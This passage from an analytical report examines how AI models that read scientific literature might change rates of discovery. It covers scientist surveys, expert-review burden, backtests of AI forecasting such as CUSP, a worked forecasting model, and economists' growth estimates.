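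Picking better drugs could matter much more than saving time on reading. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. If wider reading helped companies avoid targets that earlier research had undermined, and raised the figure to two in ten, approvals would double with the same number of trials. This gain is much less certain than the time saved, because drugs often fail in people for reasons that nobody knew and so nobody had published.

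### Growing backlogs

If ideas have become easier to produce than to test, laboratories should have more untested ideas than before. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked scientists about this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

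About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

The weak-links argument predicts this, but the evidence has limits. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and they estimated their own savings. The gap between 41% and 25% is clear but not overwhelming, and the quarter whose backlog shrank may include people whose tests run on computers. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, but the scientists would have given the same answers if the added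 hypotheses were weak.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't by itself mean more or fewer discoveries. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test all of them. With AI it thinks of 60 and still tests 20, so the backlog grows by 40 a year. Discoveries stay the same if the laboratory picks at random, and increase only if it can rank the hypotheses and test the best 20. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that the cost of physical tests will stay high as the cost of ideas falls towards zero, unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories.

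AI also saves less time than it seems to, because people have to check its output. Of those who save time with AI, nearly 90% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours saved, about five remain. In a 40-hour week, that would allow roughly 15% more work, but only if the project was limited by a lack of hours. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share on checking, in fields where a check often means another experiment.

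Most respondents also said that AI had given them more insights from other disciplines and broadened their research agendas, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. These answers agree with Hao and colleagues' finding that fields narrow as individual researchers benefit from AI. If laboratories fill their limited testing capacity with safe projects, a forecaster should expect a higher success rate and smaller discoveries.

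### The load on reviewers

When no proof checker or quick experiment is available, the check is an expert reading the work, and AI can produce candidates much faster than experts can read them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the burden. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid. A filter rejects a share t of the invalid ones and, by mistake, a share f of the valid ones. The number of candidates that an expert must read to find one valid result is

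1 + (1 − v)(1 − t)/(v(1 − f))

In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, 13 of the 200 graded answers were useful, so v was 6.5% and the graders read about 15 answers for each useful one. A filter that rejected 60% of the bad answers and lost 5% of the good ones would have cut that to about seven.

Such a filter is realistic for mathematics. Nie and colleagues built one in which an AI model searches a solution for possible errors, piece by piece, and another judges whether each error is real and serious. Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. Compared with having a model vote several times on each solution, the system cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to read by 46% on average, and by 57% after further training. On research-level problems, it rejected about 60% of invalid solutions while losing at most 5% of valid ones. It also found mistakes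 in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it.

If models produce ten times as many candidates and the filter halves the share that experts read, experts still read five times as much as before. The 5% of good results that the filter discards may also be more important than average, because the strangest correct answers are probably the most likely to look wrong. Like any model that only reads, the filter can find a flaw in an argument but can't find out whether a drug works.

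### When relying on AI erodes knowledge

In the models so far, AI either helps or fails to help. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have proposed one in which it can reduce the general knowledge that everyone draws on. In their model, a good decision needs both this general knowledge and knowledge of the particular problem. People who work hard on their own problem learn something about it and also add a little to the community's general knowledge. AI advice about the particular problem replaces some of that effort, so decisions improve at first, but people contribute less to general knowledge.

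General knowledge also makes effort more rewarding, so as it declines, people put in less effort and it declines further. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge can eventually vanish, which the economists call knowledge collapse. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

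A scientist who reads AI summaries and follows AI suggestions about what to test might resemble the people in this model. She would save time on her own project but might notice fewer of the odd results and failed methods that other people could have used. The danger seems greatest for unpublished craft knowledge, since AI can't learn it from papers and students who don't struggle with an experiment may never acquire it.

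There are good reasons to doubt that science will go this way. Scientists win grants and jobs by publishing new results, so they have a stronger motive than most people to add to general knowledge. The model also assumes that new general knowledge comes from human effort, but AI has now produced important theorems. In laboratory work, where new knowledge still comes from experiments, the outcome depends on how people use the hours they save. The scientists in Codreanu's survey say they mostly use that time for more research, which is the opposite of what collapse requires. However, two or three years of heavy AI use is a short time to notice a slow decline.

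## Asking the model itself to forecast

A model that has read a field's papers might also be able to predict what the field will find, which would save a forecaster much of the work of estimating rates and bottlenecks. AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting news events. On 5 September 2026, one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting tournament, for the first time. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems have done much worse in tests of forecasting scientific advances.

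### How answers leak into a test

It takes years to find out whether a forecast was right, so researchers usually run backtests. They ask a model to predict results that are already published but appeared after its knowledge cutoff.

Answers leak into backtests more easily than one might expect. A preprint may have appeared months before the journal article, early enough to be in the training data. Web search can also reveal answers, even when the tester limits it to old pages, because search engines get dates wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "jan 6", restricted to dates before 2020, whose first result was a misdated page about later events. If the tester writes the questions from later news, a model that detects it is in a backtest can also guess from a question that something happened.

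*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences against leaks through search: filtering results by date, having a second model check the remaining results for leaks, cutting off the data that other tools return, and blocking sites that announce the answer. None of these removes what a model remembers from training. Testers can measure the effect of that memory by comparing a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff. In *Reconstruction* (2026), models tried to recover a paper's idea from the works it cites. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers dated up to the end of January 2026 and 12.0 on later ones. Memory may explain the drop, but the later papers may also have been harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore adjusts for difficulty, for example by using human forecasts from the time.

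### CUSP

The most direct backtest on scientific advances is CUSP, which Wu, Lu and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 events in eight disciplines between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science events come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events from widely read papers and benchmark leaderboards. Wu and colleagues dated each paper by its first appearance, including as a preprint.

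GPT-4o turned the events into four kinds of question, and another model, Grok-3, threw out questions that misrepresented the source. One paper from December 2025 reported a type of opioid that makes morphine and fentanyl relieve more pain in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing. The four questions about it were whether anyone would show this by December 2025, which of four approaches would work, how the model would solve the problem, and in which month the result would appear. GPT-5.4 answered no, picked the wrong approach and guessed November 2029.

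The table gives the results for events after each model's cutoff.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Five other models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 49.1% | 45.3–52.6% | 50% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 79.2% | 43.4–69.9% | 25% |
| Propose an approach (score out of 10) | 5.04 | 3.26–4.18 | n/a |
| When will it appear? (score from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.18–0.50 | n/a |

GPT-5.4 was therefore good at recognising the right approach on a list but much worse at proposing it. Its proposals scored 6.2 out of 10 for technical detail but only 3.3 for matching what the researchers did. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for detail more than doubled, while the score for matching rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A forecaster could easily mistake the newer models' more convincing proposals for better predictions.

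Every model did about as well as chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Wu and colleagues note that always answering no would have scored 57%, because 57% of the questions have that answer. But the 49% is the average of accuracy on real claims and accuracy on altered versions of them, and always answering no would score 50% on that average. On this fairer comparison, the 49% is still below the score for always answering no, but by one percentage point instead of eight.

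The questions may be partly to blame, because some test careful reading as much as forecasting. GPT-5.4 got only 55% on events after its cutoff even when it could search the whole web, including the papers that held the answers. In one case it found the right paper but overlooked a particle-size limit added in the altered question and answered yes.

### Late dates

GPT-5.4's dates were late by a median of 6.5 months, and the other models' medians ranged from four months to more than two years. Wu and colleagues score a date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a guess that is off by a year scores 0.30. Guessing the average date of the events every time would have scored 0.857, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.27, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

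Some of the lateness comes from the sample. Every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, so an advance that took longer than a model predicted was unlikely to be included. Suppose 60 advances will arrive over the next five years, one a month, in an unpredictable order. The best guess for each is the middle of the period, month 30. A tester who checks after seven months will find seven advances, and the guesses for them will look about 26 months late on average, although nobody could have done better.

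The models may also be biased toward predicting progress too late. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is one example, from a field that was moving very fast.

### Missing knowledge or poor forecasting

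The most useful part of CUSP for whole-literature reading is an experiment on why the models fail. Wu and colleagues tested models on 500 events without search, with search limited to pre-cutoff information, and with unrestricted search. The gain from limited search shows how much the models had been missing by not having the literature of the time. They call the further gain from unrestricted search the forecasting gap.

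For events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4's date score was 0.24 without search, 0.31 with the limited search and 0.75 with unrestricted search. The limited search added 0.07, which measures the missing knowledge, and unrestricted search added another 0.44, which is the forecasting gap. There was no sign that the limited search helped with the choice of approach (82% without it, 77% with it) or with whether an advance would happen (53% and 49%). Only 123 events came after the cutoff, so these small drops could be chance.

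The 0.44 gap overstates how badly the model forecasts, because an unrestricted search can find the paper and its date. Part of the gap is therefore uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed.

To find out how much of the failure was avoidable, Wu and colleagues gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o, whose knowledge ends in October 2023, for 100 events in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, against the model's 52.5%, and 67% of the questions about approaches, against 40%. Their date score was 0.65, against 0.54. Newer models have probably closed the gap on approaches, since GPT-5.4 chose the right one 82% of the time on CUSP's AI questions as a whole, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 scored only 46% on whether an AI advance would happen, far below the people's 73%. Many of the events had already occurred when the people took part, so some may have half-remembered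 the answers, although they were supposed to skip any events they recognised.

### Predicting papers and topics

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, February 2026) tested a different skill, using 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In the main task, a model receives the titles and abstracts of the works that most influenced a later paper, and writes that paper's title and abstract. Another model then scores the match from 1 to 10. Copying one of the influential works at random scored 4.31, and GPT-5 scored 5.64. Letting GPT-5 work as an agent that could also consult the earlier literature raised its score only slightly, to 5.86. These scores overstate forecasting ability, because a real forecaster wouldn't know which works the next paper will build on.

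In another task, models predict which earlier papers authors will draw on together over the following eight months. They also predict how the share of papers on each of 202 topics and 4,334 pairs of topics will change from one year to the next. Ajith and colleagues found substantial room for improvement across their tasks. When they had models generate a year of artificial papers, the results were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. A model asked what a field will do next is likely to give an answer that is too conventional.

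Scores for predicted ideas can also reward vagueness. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) points out that researchers will always work on a question like "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?" It therefore multiplies each score by a measure of how specific the question is. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose up to five ideas for what a research community would do next. The small open model Qwen2.5 beat GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, and the researchers couldn't tell how much this breadth helped.

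*BackTrend* (September 2026) tested how well systems could find early work that later proved important. The best system found less than a fifth of it. More searching didn't fix this, because the systems found papers in the right area but couldn't tell the precursors from similar work.

Researchers tried to forecast topics long before language models could. One approach treats a field as a network in which two concepts are linked when they appear in the same paper, and a program predicts which unlinked concepts will be linked next. Mario Krenn and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind for AI research in 2023. The approach is related to Swanson's method, but it predicts what people will write about, whether or not the connection is true.

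### Sealed bets

Almost nobody who publishes lists of emerging topics goes back to check them. Sébastien Gracia, who works for a French company that makes a topic detector, proposes a remedy in Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*. A forecaster fixes four things in advance:

- the date of the forecast
- the candidates from which the list may draw
- the rule for deciding what counts as success
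- a comparison with random picks from the same candidates

The forecaster then records a digital fingerprint of the list on the Bitcoin blockchain. The list stays private, but any later change to it would be detectable.

Gracia's lists have 20 topics each. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches 100, and fails if the number drops by 30%. On biomedical papers, the lists for 2017 to 2022 had 85 successes and three failures in 120 picks. Perfect lists would have had 114 successes. Random picks from the detector's candidates would have given 26.7 successes and 15.1 failures, and random picks from all topics only 1.8 successes.

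Those lists are a backtest, and Gracia knew the outcomes when he developed the detector. An earlier version used data from after the forecast dates, including the decline in COVID-19 papers, and he had already sealed one bet with it. The company keeps the method secret. The real test will be six sealed bets, five due in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Only the last two test the exact detector behind the 85 successes.

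The detector uses only counting, with no language model. If the sealed bets succeed, they will show that publication records contain usable signs of what researchers will write about, but not that they can be used to predict discoveries. Gracia found that a strong early signal for a drug molecule predicted its survival through development no better than chance. Papers written with AI may also help topics triple by 2029, though the random picks would benefit too.

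### Predicting the results of experiments

A more practical use is predicting how an experiment will turn out. In 2025 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that language models beat human experts at predicting results in neuroscience. A later test, *SciPredict* (2026), was less encouraging. It drew 405 tasks from papers published after March 2025. Models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were, while human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought impossible to predict without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable.

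The strongest models of late 2026 predict the outcomes of experiments better than guessing. In November 2026, Tu, Liu and colleagues (*Science Prediction Universe*) gave twelve models descriptions of laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and had them rank the experiments by outcome. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is the average from guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478, although it refused 56% of the 100 public tasks because of biological safety rules. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved five hard Erdős conjectures, scored 0.43. In a typical run, it put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

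Leakage can't explain this, because nearly all the models also beat random ranking on 16 tasks that Tu and colleagues added from unpublished experiments. Scores varied widely with the quantity the models had to predict. Every model ranked a set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by conductivity (0.89 or better), but none scored above 0.07 when ranking the same electrolytes by the voltage range they could withstand.

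These results allow a rough estimate of how useful a model's ranking is. The earlier example assumed a model that put five of the ten working molecules in its top 100 out of 1,000. With a ranking score of 0.4, and assuming that predictions and results both follow bell curves, the top 100 would contain about four of the ten, compared with one by chance. Four is only a rough guide, because a screen of 1,000 molecules may be harder than these tasks, which typically had 16 experiments.

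The old weaknesses remain. Models overestimated their own scores by 0.20 on average, and those that expected higher scores did hardly any better. GPT-6 Astra did no better when it worked nearly five times as long. The models' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), largely because the models assumed that results rise or fall steadily with temperature, concentration and so on. These results don't test whether late-2026 models can predict if an advance will happen, the question on which the models tested in CUSP did worst.

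Predictions improve when a model can see recent results from the same project. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 AI training experiments from the earlier experiments in each run. The simplest rule, repeating the last score, had an error of 0.608, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.211. Models have now closed half of the gap between those two errors.

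### Getting a usable forecast

Models are most useful when the possible answers are already listed. GPT-5.4 chose well among four approaches, and its confidence on those questions was close to its accuracy. A forecaster can therefore ask experts to name the rival approaches to a problem and then ask a model for the probability of each. Models' rankings of experiments are also useful. Averaging rankings from several models helps, but it can't remove the errors they share.

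AI forecasters are better suited to predicting totals with a long record, such as next year's drug approvals, than single findings. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. A finding that nobody has made yet has no such record. Even for totals, the forecaster should check that the model beats last year's figure or a continued trend. With plenty of data, ordinary statistical software may do as well. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models given 100 examples from new datasets performed about as well as the best conventional programs.

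A forecaster shouldn't ask a model how much AI's ability to read a field's literature will speed up that field. This is a conditional question, about how one change would affect an outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute still think AI systems are behind superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

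A forecaster can correct the model's forecasts by collecting goals that researchers announced before its cutoff, including any they have since missed, and asking the model for the chance that each would be met within a year. If its answers average 20% and researchers met 30% of the goals, its forecasts are too low, and the forecaster can raise similar ones by about half. Because the goals come from old documents, the choice of questions doesn't leak the answers. This is better than subtracting 6.5 months from every date, because that figure comes from a sample that contains only successes, and almost half of GPT-5.4's dates were wrong by more than two years.

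Overconfidence needs a similar correction. Let b be the usual rate at which such events happen and p the model's probability. The corrected probability is

b + k × (p − b)

where k is the share of the model's past departures from b that turned out to be justified. Suppose 30% of such goals are usually met, and only 40% were met when the model said 80%. It moved 50 points from the usual rate when ten were justified, so k is 0.2, and a new forecast of 60% becomes 36%. If k is close to zero, the forecaster should just use b.

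Human experts are still better than the model at judging which questions are predictable. A forecaster can have experts sort the questions first, then use the model's forecasts for those they consider predictable and the base rate for the rest.

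## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecast that comes straight from a model is a number without the assumptions behind it. A forecaster who builds the number from its parts can see which assumption it depends on, and can change that assumption when new evidence arrives. The calculation needs six inputs:

- g, the field's starting rate
- p, the share of project time that goes on steps that depend on reading
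- s, how many times as fast those steps become
- B, the backlog of answers already in print
- k, the rate at which models work through the backlog
- V, the number of results a year that the field can verify

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A field produces 100 results a year. Steps that depend on reading take 20% of the time on each project, and models make those steps ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a project then takes 82% of its old time. If researchers spend the time they save on more projects, they produce 100/0.82, or about 122, results a year.

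Published papers also contain 150 answers that nobody has noticed. Models find them at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, so each year they find about 39% of those that remain. Adding the two sources together gives

results in year n = g/(1 − p + p/s) + B × (e^(−k(n−1)) − e^(−kn))

| Year | Regular flow | From the backlog | Total | Output if the field can verify only 110 | Queue at the end of the year |
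|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 59 | 181 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 122 | 36 | 158 | 110 | 119 |
| 3 | 122 | 22 | 144 | 110 | 152 |
| 4 | 122 | 13 | 135 | 110 | 178 |
| 5 | 122 | 8 | 130 | 110 | 197 |
| Long run | 122 | 0 | 122 | 110 | grows by 12 a year |

If nothing limits verification, output jumps to 181 results a year, then falls towards 122 as the backlog runs out. If the field can verify only 110 results a year, output stays at 110 and the rest queue for verification. After five years, the queue would take nearly two years to clear.

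Extrapolating from the first year greatly overestimates later output. A forecaster who treated 181 results as the new annual rate would predict 1,810 over ten years, but the field would produce 1,369. One who treated the 81% rise as an annual growth rate would predict over 1,900 results in year five alone, when the field would produce 130. If the field can verify only 110 results a year, a forecaster who made either mistake using announced rather than confirmed results would overshoot by even more.

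### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, with no limit on verification. The ranges are guesses. Without AI, the field would produce 1,000 results in ten years.

| Input | Range | Results in year one | Results over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the example) | | 181 | 1,369 |
| Share of time on reading-dependent steps | 5% to 50% | 164 to 241 | 1,196 to 1,967 |
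| Speed-up of those steps | 3 to 100 times | 174 to 184 | 1,303 to 1,396 |
| Backlog | 50 to 450 answers | 142 to 299 | 1,269 to 1,666 |
| Rate of working through the backlog | 0.2 to 2 a year | 149 to 252 | 1,349 to 1,370 |

The backlog matters most in a one-year forecast. Over ten years, the share of time matters most, though the backlog still matters a good deal. The speed-up hardly matters in either case. The economics newsletter Noahpinion predicts that AI will reduce the effort of understanding the literature to almost zero, but in the example that would raise the regular flow only from 122 to 125.

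A limit on verification caps the forecast, whatever the other inputs are. If the field can verify only 110 results a year, every row of the table gives 1,100 results over ten years. A forecaster should therefore estimate V first, and spend time on the other inputs only if V is high enough for them to change the forecast.

V can rise without more tests if a larger share of them succeeds. A field that runs 1,100 tests a year, 10% of which succeed, gets 110 results. If models picked better candidates and 15% of the tests succeeded, the same laboratories could produce 165 results a year, and the queue in the example would disappear by the third year.

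The forecaster often won't know whether the limit applies. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it does. The average ten-year total is then about 1,207. Neither case would produce that total, so it is better to publish both totals with their probabilities.

The patent libraries and other historical cases provide a check on the regular flow. They suggest a lasting gain of about 15% when everyone gains access at once, with a range of 5% to 36%, which includes the example's 22%. Both figures estimate the same gain, so multiplying them would count it twice. Limited adoption may also reduce the gain. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI by 2030. If only the people behind those papers gained, and they gained 20%, the field as a whole would gain 6%.

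The starting rate may also already include some of AI's contribution. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Charles Jones raises the possibility that AI is just the latest invention needed to keep that rate from falling. If so, adding 22% to the old trend counts part of the gain twice.

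### Mathematics

The Erdős problems are a good place to try the procedure because people have collected more counts on them than on any other set of open questions. The measure is the number of problems that leave Thomas Bloom's open list in 2027.

The starting rate is a guess because nobody has published a yearly record from before AI. Of the 1,105 problems listed in October 2025, 420 were no longer open, which is about seven a year over roughly 60 years. The forecast starts at ten a year to allow for the growing number of mathematicians.

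The two sweeps of the list in late 2025 suggested a backlog of 20 to 50 forgotten answers. Models had found 15 to 18 of them by the end of that year, leaving 5 to 32. At the example's rate of 0.5 a year, 3 to 19 would remain at the end of 2026, and models would find 1 to 8 of those in 2027.

AI models that read the literature might also help mathematicians solve more problems each year. The one direct experiment, on integer sequences, found no gain from a library, though it could have missed a gain of about 20%. If mathematicians start at ten problems a year, that means zero to two extra.

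Most of the increase would come from reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 hard conjectures that Bloom chose. At the same success rate and the same limit of $300 a problem, one pass over all 652 problems open in August would solve about 19 and cost at most $196,000. Because the sample is small, the number solved could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65. The other problems look easier and the models of 2027 will be stronger, so 19 is probably too low.

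Together, these estimates give 30 to 39 problems in 2027, compared with a starting rate of ten. Whole-literature reading would account for between one and ten of them. Verification shouldn't reduce the total much where models write their proofs in Lean.

### Drug development

For drugs, the forecast starts from the 2018 to 2024 rate of about 50 new approvals a year. Drugs take so long to develop that projects begun before the current AI models existed will supply nearly all approvals into the 2030s.

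IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells AI services, cites a 2026 cancer conference analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and eight had completed Phase 2, the first real test of whether a treatment works. Even if all eight were approved in the same year, they would add 16% to that year's total approvals. Some of them would probably have reached patients without AI, and "AI-enabled" covers much more than reading papers.

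The later years of the forecast depend on guesses. Suppose 500 drugs enter trials each year, trials take six years, and one drug in ten wins approval. Suppose also that companies use models that have read the literature to avoid doubtful targets, which raises the success rate to 12% for drugs that enter trials from 2028. Approvals would stay at 50 a year through 2033, then rise to 60 a year. The total for 2027 to 2036 would be 530 instead of 500, a gain of 6%. If the success rate doubled to 20%, the total would be 650, a gain of 30%. Faster reading adds no approvals in this calculation because the number of drugs entering trials stays the same.

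Virtual cells, models that predict how cells respond to a drug, could change the success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several major releases in 2025, but notes that researchers still have to confirm the predictions by experiment.

The count of new drugs would also miss much of medicine's backlog. Unread connections often point to new uses for drugs that doctors already prescribe, as with the cancer drug that Co-Scientist suggested for liver fibrosis. A forecast of benefits to patients should therefore also count newly approved uses.

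LEAP's panel instead forecast the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered ones. The median expert said 5% by 2030 and 25% by 2040, and superforecasters said 45% by 2040. The number of approvals could barely change even if these forecasts are right, because an AI-discovered drug can replace one that the same company would have found another way. A few very popular drugs could also account for most of the sales.

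### Why published forecasts disagree

Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly productivity growth range from 0.07 to 18 percentage points, according to a table in Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. Most of the forecasters accept similar facts about today's models and differ on one or two inputs.

**The share of the work that AI speeds up.** Amodei, quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reconstructs that figure from Amdahl's law by assuming that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight that must happen in sequence, which caps the speed-up at tenfold. But if AI made routine work only ten times as fast, which the paper calls plausible, research overall would be 5.3 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would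 take 9 to 19 years. The routine 90% also includes running assays and screening compounds. Forecasters who think that work with cells, animals and patients limits the pace of biology will assume AI can speed up a far smaller share, and the same formula will give them a far smaller speed-up.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, mainly because AI researchers can multiply much faster than human ones. Bloom and colleagues' equation can be used to roughly estimate the research effort this would take. A century of US productivity growth at 1.5% a year multiplies productivity by 4.4. Fitting that into ten years requires growth ten times as fast, while ideas become as much harder to find in the decade as they normally would in a century. By the end of the ten years, research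 effort would have to reach about 1,600 times today's level with the exponent of 3.4, or about 150 times with the lower value of 1.8. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same two opposing forces, AI's contribution and the rising effort that progress requires, and calls reliable forecasts very difficult for that reason.

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He left out any effect on the process of science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within the decade. In terms of the worked example, he set both the lasting gain and the backlog to zero. His estimate therefore covers only AI doing existing work more cheaply, and isn't evidence against a forecast of faster discovery. It is also sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other published estimates of the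 share of tasks AI can do and the saving on each, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his rate.

Jones and Tonetti, whose model includes the automation of research, reported in February 2026 that output would be 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. By the end of March they had revised the 40-year figure to 13%, and they warn that the numbers may change again. One of two inputs that keep the gain small is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy by value, at infinite speed, their formula gives a gain in output of 19% when σ is 0.3, 50% when it is 0.5, and 238% when it is 0.75.

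The other input is how much faster machines improve than people. In the main case the gap is 3.6 percentage points a year, the average for US private business since 1950. When Jones and Tonetti use the computer industry's 9.5 points for the whole economy, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the same case. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

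**Access to knowledge.** Jones and Tonetti also hold constant φ, the exponent on the stock of existing ideas. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI plausibly raises φ by making it easier to find, combine and build on earlier work. Whole-literature reading has this effect, and Jones and Tonetti's model is very sensitive to it. In their model, Φ measures the feedback from ideas to automation and back to ideas, and is proportional to 1/(1 − φ). The long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the main case φ is −2, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. Raising φ by only about 0.15 would bring Φ to 1, where the formula has no finite answer and growth explodes.

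That result has little bearing on the next few decades. When Φ is close to 1, the economy takes a very long time to approach its long-run path, and in the main case growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. A forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead can mostly ignore this argument, but forecasting a century ahead requires accounting for it and estimating φ far more precisely than anyone has managed.

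### What expert surveys add

Surveys show how widely informed people differ, but few cover the rate of scientific discovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, while most official and private forecasts are closer to 2%. In a scenario where AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030, which economists thought 14% likely, they expected 3.5%. Their range for 2050 in that scenario was 1% to 7%.

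Economists agreed that AI could raise growth most by speeding up research. Respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh an ageing population and political instability. Others pointed to slow adoption, limited energy supply and the time it takes to build data centres. They therefore disagree partly about the inputs in the worked example and partly about what happens to a verified discovery.

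In June and July 2026, the institute's panel answered questions closer to medicine. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023. Many respondents doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Forecasts of outcomes like these need to account for how quickly people receive what science has already found, as well as how quickly findings can be verified.

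Experts' forecasts of AI's abilities have been too slow. In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. AI did so in the autumn of 2026. Some forecasts were low for a reason unrelated to AI's ability. Those respondents treated the award as the test, and the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Forecasters should check whether each survey question concerns the discovery or its certification.

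The same thing happened with a software benchmark. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI would complete with 80% reliability. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

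The experts underestimated how quickly AI would become able to do certain tasks, but raising every forecast of scientific progress to correct for this would be a mistake. In the worked example, the underestimate mostly affects the speed-up, s, which is the input that matters least. The correction is large in mathematics, where AI can now do almost the whole job, and small in drug development.

Forecasts about AI research itself fall between the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts put the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. By Amdahl's law, tripling the pace of research requires AI to speed up steps that take at least two-thirds of the time. Experiments on scarce chips may take more than a third of the time.

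### What to track

A forecaster should write down in advance which observations would change each input to the forecast, and check once a year whether any of them have occurred.

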